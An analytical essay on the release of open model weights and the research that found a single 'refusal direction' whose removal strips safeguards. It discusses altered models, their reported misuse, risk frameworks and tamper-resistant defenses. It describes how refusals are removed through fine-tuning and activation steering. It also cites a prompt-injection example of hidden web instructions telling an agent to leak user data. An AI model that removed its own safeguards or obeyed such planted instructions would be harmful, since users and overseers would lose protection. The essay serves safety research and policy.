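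Altered models run on people's own computers, where the original developer can't see how they are used, so WXXI News could offer only anecdotes. Several accounts on X said they had generated pornography, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched an attack. Altered models also have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the Nebraska consortium, worried less about the information the models provide than about their encouragement, because some responded enthusiastically to violent plans. These anecdotes don't show how often misuse happens, or whether the people involved could have managed just as well without an altered model.

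### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that an action adds to what was already possible. If $R_1$ is the expected harm when someone takes the action and $R_0$ is the expected harm when they don't, the marginal risk is

$M = R_1 - R_0$

If scammers can already get equally convincing emails from closed chatbots and ready-made templates, publishing the weights of a model that can write them adds almost nothing to the risk from scam emails, however harmful the emails are.

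*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied this idea to open models, comparing them with closed models and older technologies. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, summarizes its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the defenses that exist without them.
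4. Present evidence of the risk that open weights would add.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In 2024, the framework's developers used it to review earlier work on misuse and often found the evidence insufficient, but this does not show that there was no added risk. Marginal risk also measures only harm, so someone would have to weigh any benefits of altered models separately. The toolmaker argued for such benefits, telling NPR that a few companies should not decide what is acceptable and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

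### Publishing the weights

A closed model of similar ability is not secure either. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But the developer of a closed model can monitor use, ban accounts and repair faults. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made a model excessively flattering. Casper and colleagues point out that no developer can roll back open weights in this way, because copies remain in circulation.

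How much this matters depends on what the model can do. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. But the best open models are not far behind the best closed ones, so an ability that developers now guard closely in a closed model could soon be available in an open model without working safeguards.

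A developer who compares a new open model only with the previous one can also miss a growing risk. If each release adds 5% to the risk left by the last, ten releases add about 63%, even though each increase looks acceptable on its own. Bengio and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about this. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models grow.

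### Publishing the finding

Arditi and colleagues argued that their paper on refusal did not substantially change the risk from models whose weights were already public, because people already knew how to undo refusals by fine-tuning. They conceded that their method was simpler and made removing refusals marginally easier. They also thought that the models of 2024 might pose a relatively low risk of misuse, but that this could soon change.

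One objection is that an easier method lets more people remove refusals. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing safeguards may once have required someone more informed and persistent, but is now much easier for the average person. The head of Alice, which tests AI models for safety, made a similar point to NPR, though his company sells protection against such risks.

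Whether easier removal of refusals lets more people get altered models depends on whether people share copies. Suppose 10,000 people want an altered copy of a model, 100 of them could make one by fine-tuning, and 2,000 could make one by an easier method. If nobody shares copies, the easier method raises the number who can have one from 100 to 2,000. But if one of the original 100 posts a copy that the others can run, all 10,000 can have one without the easier method. Tse and colleagues describe this pattern of a skilled team stripping a model's safeguards and ordinary users downloading the result.

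Sharing therefore supports Arditi and colleagues' argument when a model is popular, because someone was likely to alter it anyway. The support is weaker for obscure or brand-new models. The toolmaker claims to have removed the safeguards from one new model within 90 minutes of its release, and slower methods would leave a longer gap before an altered copy appeared. Easy alteration also weakens the hosting sites' main remedy, which is taking down harmful models. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions, but it is less of a barrier if those users can easily make their own copies.

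It is also unclear how much the paper contributed to the change. Arditi and colleagues published in June 2024, but the tool described in *The Irish Times* came out in 2025 and, according to NPR, became more popular from February 2026. People with no technical training can do little with a research paper until someone turns it into easy-to-use software, though the team's published code may have made that step easier. But Zou and colleagues had already used a happiness vector to make one model comply with harmful requests in 2023. Others were probably close to the same discovery, so keeping the paper private might have delayed the altered models without preventing them.

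Arditi and colleagues also defended publication by arguing that policymakers need to know how fragile refusals are. A company that believes refusals will hold after release may publish a model it would otherwise withhold. But if people already knew from fine-tuning that refusals were easy to undo, the paper gave neither attackers nor policymakers much new information. Its clearest additional benefit was an explanation of why refusals are fragile, which other researchers could test and use in designing defenses.

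Risk frameworks have since taken into account that others can remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend full release only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable without those safeguards. They want developers to test models against many kinds of alteration, including steering and fine-tuning. It is hard to say how much of this advice came from the research on refusal and how much from earlier work on fine-tuning.

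The team's judgment was reasonable when applied to skilled people in 2024, who already had another way to remove refusals. It looks weaker for casual users in 2026, though the available figures don't separate the paper's effect from those of the tools or better open models. A stronger test would compare how soon altered copies of comparable models appeared before and after the paper, and how many people ran them.

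### Safeguards that might survive release

Anyone running a downloaded model can leave out separate filters, so lasting protection has to be in the weights. Refusal training changes the weights, but it only trains the model to refuse requests for dangerous knowledge and doesn't remove that knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it.

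The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes careful selection and filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. It cites an experiment in which researchers filtered out text related to biological hazards before training. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning the dangerous material through later fine-tuning than models with defenses added after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar figure, apparently from the same experiment. The two reports also share contributors, including Stephen Casper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews.

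Filtering a model's training data does not make its refusals harder to remove, but it reduces the dangerous knowledge that the model could reveal without them. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests.

Even for knowledge, filtering has gaps:

- The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers put a textbook or scientific paper in its prompt. Circuit breakers helped against this, but did not survive tampering.
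- Some dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A model that can find and fix security flaws in software may also help someone exploit them.
- Filters make mistakes. The filtering in one study took less than 1% of the computing used for training, but it also threw out many harmless documents.
- Results vary. OpenAI researchers found one version of filtering ineffective in the company's own open models.

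Tamper-resistant training aims to make a safeguard hard to undo after release. One form is unlearning, which tries to suppress dangerous knowledge a model has already acquired. Papers proposing such defenses often report that the defenses withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defenses lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples, and they call risk mitigation for open-weight models immature.

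Longer-lasting defenses against tampering tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency. Even a defense that withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps might add only minutes of work and tens of dollars to an attack. Most tests of tamper resistance use fine-tuning, so there is little evidence on how well these defenses withstand other kinds of alteration.

Casper and colleagues also checked which safeguards developers reported for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025:

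| Safeguard | Purpose | Families reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | Keep harmful material out of training | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Make safeguards harder to undo | 0 |
| Tests on deliberately altered copies | Find the worst case before release | 1 |
| Staged release | Find problems while access is still limited | 0 |
| Tracing altered copies | Follow how models spread and change | 0 |

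A developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. Some of the six accounts of data selection were only a few sentences long, and some covered later safety training rather than the pre-training data, where filtering seems to matter most.

OpenAI was the only developer that reported tests on altered copies. Before releasing its open models in August 2025, it fine-tuned copies for harmful uses and reported that even these did not reach its threshold for high capability. This kind of test is more informative than measuring how often the original model refuses, because it doesn't assume that refusals will remain in place. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and attackers may later find better ways to draw out a model's capabilities.

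Staged release gives developers more time to find such problems. In 2026 Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to a new model, then opened it more widely through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The company could have kept the weights private if the partners had found a serious danger, but it could not make them private again after publishing them.

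Since developers can't count on any of these measures to prevent misuse after release, the Singapore Consensus now treats societal resilience as a separate research priority. This means preparing for misuse with protections outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and fixing software flaws faster. These protections don't depend on a model refusing, and they also apply to people who never use AI. However, they are mostly untested against AI-related threats, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well they work.

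## Did the releases move outside research from prompts to internals?

The case that published weights changed outside research on AI safety rests on four claims:

1. Before the releases, outsiders studied the safety behavior of chat models mostly by varying prompts.
2. The releases made experiments on the internals of such models possible.
3. Outsiders took up those experiments.
4. Without the releases, they would not have done so.

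If all four are true, the releases led outsiders to do more research on internals. That wouldn't mean they did less research on prompts, because both kinds could have grown.

### Outside research before Llama 2-Chat

The first claim is roughly right about refusal. The leading chat models of early 2023 ran on their developers' servers, and outsiders could do little more than send them text. Arditi and colleagues describe a large body of work on getting past refusals by changing the input, with methods ranging from social engineering to computer-generated strings.

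Outside researchers were studying the internals of language models before Meta released Llama 2, so the claim is wrong about language models in general. *Activation Engineering*, an index of forum posts, lists a December 2022 post on causal directions in activations. It also lists the first post on steering GPT-2 XL, from May 13, 2023, two months before the Llama 2 release. Outside researchers already knew how to change activations, but they couldn't study trained refusals in GPT-2 because it hadn't been trained to refuse.

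"Outsider" is also a loose category. One version of the GPT-2 XL paper lists seven affiliations for Turner and colleagues, including DeepMind, Anthropic, the University of Bristol and "independent researcher". The model was public, so anyone could have run their experiments, but some of the team worked at AI laboratories by the time that version appeared.

### From a forum post to a NeurIPS paper

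In the summer of 2023, Nina Panickssery did some of the work that led to the refusal direction while in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Her mentor was Evan Hubinger. On August 9, a few weeks after the Llama 2 release, she published a post on steering sycophancy in a chat model. In *Red teaming language models via activation engineering* (2023), she then proposed using the same technique on refusal.

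Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem, usually test many prompts. Panickssery explicitly proposed changing the model's activations as an alternative. She reasoned that if a small change produced an unwanted behavior, some unusual prompt could probably produce it too. If no small change did, that might be a stronger guarantee of safety than a long list of prompts that had failed to produce the behavior.

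She tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. When asked whether it liked cereal, the model normally replied that it had no personal preferences. With the refusal vector subtracted, it answered that it loved cereal.

One reader asked how much effort with prompts a model could be expected to resist if it withstood a vector of a certain strength. The proposal didn't include a way to calibrate the test like this, and it needed one because most attackers of a commercial model can only use prompts. Another reader noted that nobody could use the technique on GPT-4 without being able to change its activations.

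Panickssery later mentored Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a similar program at Berkeley. There they ran the patching experiments on attention heads in the same Llama model. Arditi continued the work with Aaquib Syed in the next winter's MATS cohort, where Neel Nanda supervised the project with Wes Gurnee as co-supervisor. NeurIPS published the paper by Arditi and colleagues in its main track in 2024.

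The paper lists Arditi, its lead author, as independent. His coauthors' affiliations include two universities in the United States and ETH Zürich. The paper credits another coauthor, Panickssery of Anthropic, with first proposing to look for a linear refusal direction.

### What came with the weights and what did not

| Stage | What the published weights provided | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
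| Proposal, 2023 | Activations of Llama 2-Chat 7B | A place in MATS; Hubinger's mentoring; example questions written with Claude 2 and GPT-4 |
| Patching experiments, December 2023 | Activations of the same model, down to single attention heads | A place in SPAR; Panickssery's mentoring |
| Paper, 2024 | Activations of 13 chat models; Llama Guard 2, an open model that judged the replies | A place in MATS; supervision by Nanda and Gurnee; grants; donated computing; software; published sets of harmful requests |

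The Long-Term Future Fund supported Arditi and Obeso with grant funding, and AI Safety Support did the same for Arditi and Syed. Florian Tramèr, a computer security researcher, helped with computing resources.

None of these experiments could have been done with text access alone, which supports the second claim. But anyone could download the same weights, so the weights don't explain why this group did the research. Mentors and grants explain that better, but they don't explain why the group studied refusal. A mentor could equally have suggested another project on GPT-2 XL, but to study refusal the group needed a chat model that refused.

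The research also depended on software. Arditi and colleagues used TransformerLens, a package for reading and changing activations, in their early experiments. After they posted a preview of their results, a reader who wanted to repeat the Llama 3 experiments reported that the package didn't seem to support that model yet, even though its weights were public.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that open models can require a lot of computing power and expertise, and points to shared software as a partial remedy. Hugging Face's Transformers package, for example, lets researchers use the same code to train many models, generate text from them or inspect their internal states. The mentoring programs also produced teaching material, such as *Implementing activation steering*, a tutorial for newcomers with working code that came out of the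 autumn 2023 MATS cohort.

This is one case, and people documented it because it succeeded. It doesn't show how many people downloaded Llama 2 without a mentor and gave up, or how many mentored projects failed.

A different team also studied Llama 2-Chat in 2023. In *Forbidden Facts*, the team told the 7-billion-parameter model to complete a factual statement but forbade it to say the correct answer. They divided the model into 1,057 components and found that 41 were enough to suppress the answer reliably. The model was responding to conflicting instructions rather than refusing a harmful request, but this is still the sort of behavior that requires a chat model. The Llama 2 steering paper is less independent evidence because Panickssery and Hubinger were both among its authors.

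### Would outsiders have studied refusal anyway?

Vicuna, an earlier chat model, is the best evidence that researchers would have studied the internals of refusal without Llama 2-Chat. In tests by Zou and colleagues, it refused nearly all harmful requests that came without a jailbreak, so researchers could have looked for a refusal direction in it. That work would still have depended on released weights, because Vicuna's developers built it from the first Llama, whose weights Meta had shared. The release of Llama 2-Chat probably made research on refusal faster and easier to compare between teams, but the release of the first Llama did more to make it possible.

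Enthusiasm for steering could instead explain the move to internals. In 2023, the forum post *open problems in activation engineering* said the method had plenty of "low-hanging fruit". The accompanying list, *Open Problems in Activation Engineering*, encouraged readers to "throw a million darts and see what sticks". One of its suggestions was to apply steering to circuits that researchers had already found in GPT-2. Newcomers who followed it would have studied internals without a chat model, though they probably wouldn't have studied refusal. This suggests that the chat releases influenced the subject of the research more than the method.

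The dates don't show whether the releases moved outside research from prompts to internals. Panickssery's sycophancy post appeared a few weeks after Llama 2, so the release may have prompted it. But the post also appeared in the middle of a program whose participants were meant to produce research, which could explain the timing too.

Counting papers by subject would be a better test. Before the chat releases, outsiders could study how GPT-2 represents sentiment, but not how it refuses requests, because it wasn't trained to refuse them. If the releases made the difference, internal studies of refusal should have grown much faster after July 2023 than those of sentiment, whereas both should have grown at similar rates if the cause was mentoring and enthusiasm. No one seems to have published such a count.

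Developers could also have opened up the internals of their models without releasing the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared service for this kind of research. The researcher writes an experiment as ordinary code and sends it to a server that already holds the model. The server makes the requested changes during the run and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. NDIF hosts open-weight models, but a company could run a similar service for a closed one. According to the paper, commercial APIs at the time gave no access to activations or gradients. Outside researchers therefore got access to internals through published weights.

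Laboratories would have studied the internals of their own models even without open-weight releases, as Anthropic did when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the field didn't need open weights to exist. But this in-house work gave outsiders no access to the models' internals.

### How many researchers made the move

Most interpretability papers kept studying weak models after stronger open-weight ones were released. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took 184 papers from a survey of interpretability and recorded the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model each paper studied. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. Better open models were available by then, so the team suggests that engineering and infrastructure also held researchers back. For instance, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte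 of GPU memory to run.

The figure shows that releasing weights isn't enough to make researchers use them. But these papers cover interpretability in general, and a weak model may be a sensible choice for studying grammar or arithmetic, so the figure doesn't show that safety researchers ignored chat models.

*Modelpedia* (2026) provides a more recent but rougher measure. It used a language model to extract 1,026 findings from papers accepted at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024 and 2025, and sorted the findings by type of evidence. Interventional findings come from changing something in the model, as in steering. Correlational findings come from measuring and comparing without changing anything inside the model, and observational findings only describe a pattern.

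Most of the findings were correlational. A minority of researchers used interventional or observational evidence, mostly from open models. This fits the second claim, because interventions usually need weights. It supports the third less strongly, because most researchers who had the weights didn't intervene.

The catalog can't show how many studies relied on prompts, because a correlation may come from a model's replies or from its activations. It also covers image models, and its creators analyzed only the roughly 15% of papers with the highest automatic relevance scores.

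### Internal research joined prompt research

No evidence suggests that prompt research declined. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreak prompts for African languages, tested eight closed models and six open-weight ones. Its developers ran the open models through a hosting company's API, sending text and reading the replies as they did with the closed models.

Publishing weights also helped researchers who study prompts, because several companies can host the same open model and sell cheap access to it, and researchers can compare its answers with those of closed models. *TukaBench*, a prompt-based study, also used larger open models than many steering studies do. Its open models have at least 27 billion parameters, and one has 120 billion. The model licenses cited in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) are for models with 1, 3 and 8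 billion parameters.

Researchers also use open weights to write better prompts. They can optimize an adversarial suffix on an open model and then try it on a closed one, though Arditi and colleagues note that it is unclear how well such prompts transfer. *Forbidden Facts* reports that many of the components that suppress an answer rely on faulty rules of thumb, and it exploits one of these with prompts designed by hand.

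Research on model internals in turn relies on research on prompts. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and other collections that researchers had assembled to test refusals and jailbreaks. Without those collections, they would have had to write and check hundreds of requests themselves.

Internal studies can make up a growing share of outside research without replacing prompt studies. Suppose outsiders publish 100 prompt studies and 5 internal studies in one year, and 300 and 60 three years later. The share of internal studies rises from about 5% to 17%, although the number of prompt studies has tripled. The rise in papers with "steer" in the abstract is good evidence that internal research grew, but without a matching count of prompt studies, it can't show whether outsiders' attention shifted from prompts to internals.

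### What small chat models made easy to study

The available models also influenced which questions researchers asked. Refusal in a single reply is easy to measure, because a chat model tends to begin its refusals with one of a few stock openings. Arditi and colleagues took advantage of this with a quick score that doesn't require the model to write anything. They add up the probabilities of the first tokens that typically begin a refusal. If the total is $P$, the score is

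$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$

A total of 0.9 gives a score of about 2.2, and a total of 0.1 gives about −2.2. Computing the score takes one prediction per request, so a researcher can compare many candidate directions in minutes.

The team also used the score to filter its data, removing harmful requests that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This made for a clean contrast but left out the borderline requests where a model's decision is hardest to predict.

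Long tasks are harder to study in this way. An AI agent that searches the web, writes code and checks its work may produce 100,000 tokens before it does anything wrong. Scoring such a run takes 100,000 predictions instead of one, and a researcher must then work out which ones mattered. Deception is also harder to study this way because it has no standard opening phrase. To identify a lie, a researcher needs to know both what the model wrote and what it represents as true.

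Panickssery had aimed her proposal at these harder problems, speculating that steering might reveal hidden goals, such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. In one example, she subtracted the refusal vector and asked Llama 2-Chat whether it wanted to take over the world. It replied, "I must say that I want to take over the world!" But the same vector also made it claim to feel sadness and to enjoy cereal. The simplest explanation is that steering stopped the model from denying that it has wants or feelings. A small model that only answers questions has little opportunity to act on a hidden goal, so the experiment couldn't show whether it had one.

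Open-weight models now include very large models and reasoning models, so a lack of published weights no longer prevents research on larger models and longer tasks. Researchers who keep to models of 1 to 8 billion parameters therefore have other reasons, such as the cost of computing, the available software or the wish to compare their results with earlier papers.

### The dispute over refusal as a subject

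When Arditi's team posted its preview in 2024, one reader was disappointed that researchers worried about catastrophic risks had taken refusal seriously. The reader thought that a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned, or at most violates its developer's content policy.

Nanda replied that the project was mainly a test of interpretability, meant to find out whether the team understood a model's internals well enough to do something on a real task. The team was not claiming that refusal was among the most important safety problems. He agreed that refusal has little to do with deceptive models, a problem he said he cared about a lot. But he thought refusals would matter for preventing misuse once models could help terrorists make better biological weapons, at least for models behind an API.

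Another critic doubted the value of refusal as a test. He didn't consider the result useful in practice, so it gave him no more confidence in the team's methods. A defender of the work replied that interpretability researchers can search a model for any concept that happens to be easy to find and then report it, an example of the streetlight effect, but that Arditi's team had chosen a behavior the field already considered important. The critic accepted that this made the results slightly better.

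The defender is right that the team didn't pick refusal from a list of concepts because it had turned out to be a single direction. But refusal was also convenient to study, because it had a clear signal, ready-made test sets and small models that displayed it. Researchers can choose a problem because it is important and still prefer the version that is easiest to measure.

Other readers argued that refusal will matter more as models become agents. One gave the example of a model that, while browsing the web, finds a page with hidden instructions to send out its user's private data. The model's owner would want it to refuse, even though the instructions look like a request. Another reader pointed out that an AI with real responsibilities has to refuse orders from people who lack the authority to give them. In both cases, the model has to determine whose instructions to follow. The 2024 experiments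 could not test this because each prompt contained one request from one user, either harmful or harmless.
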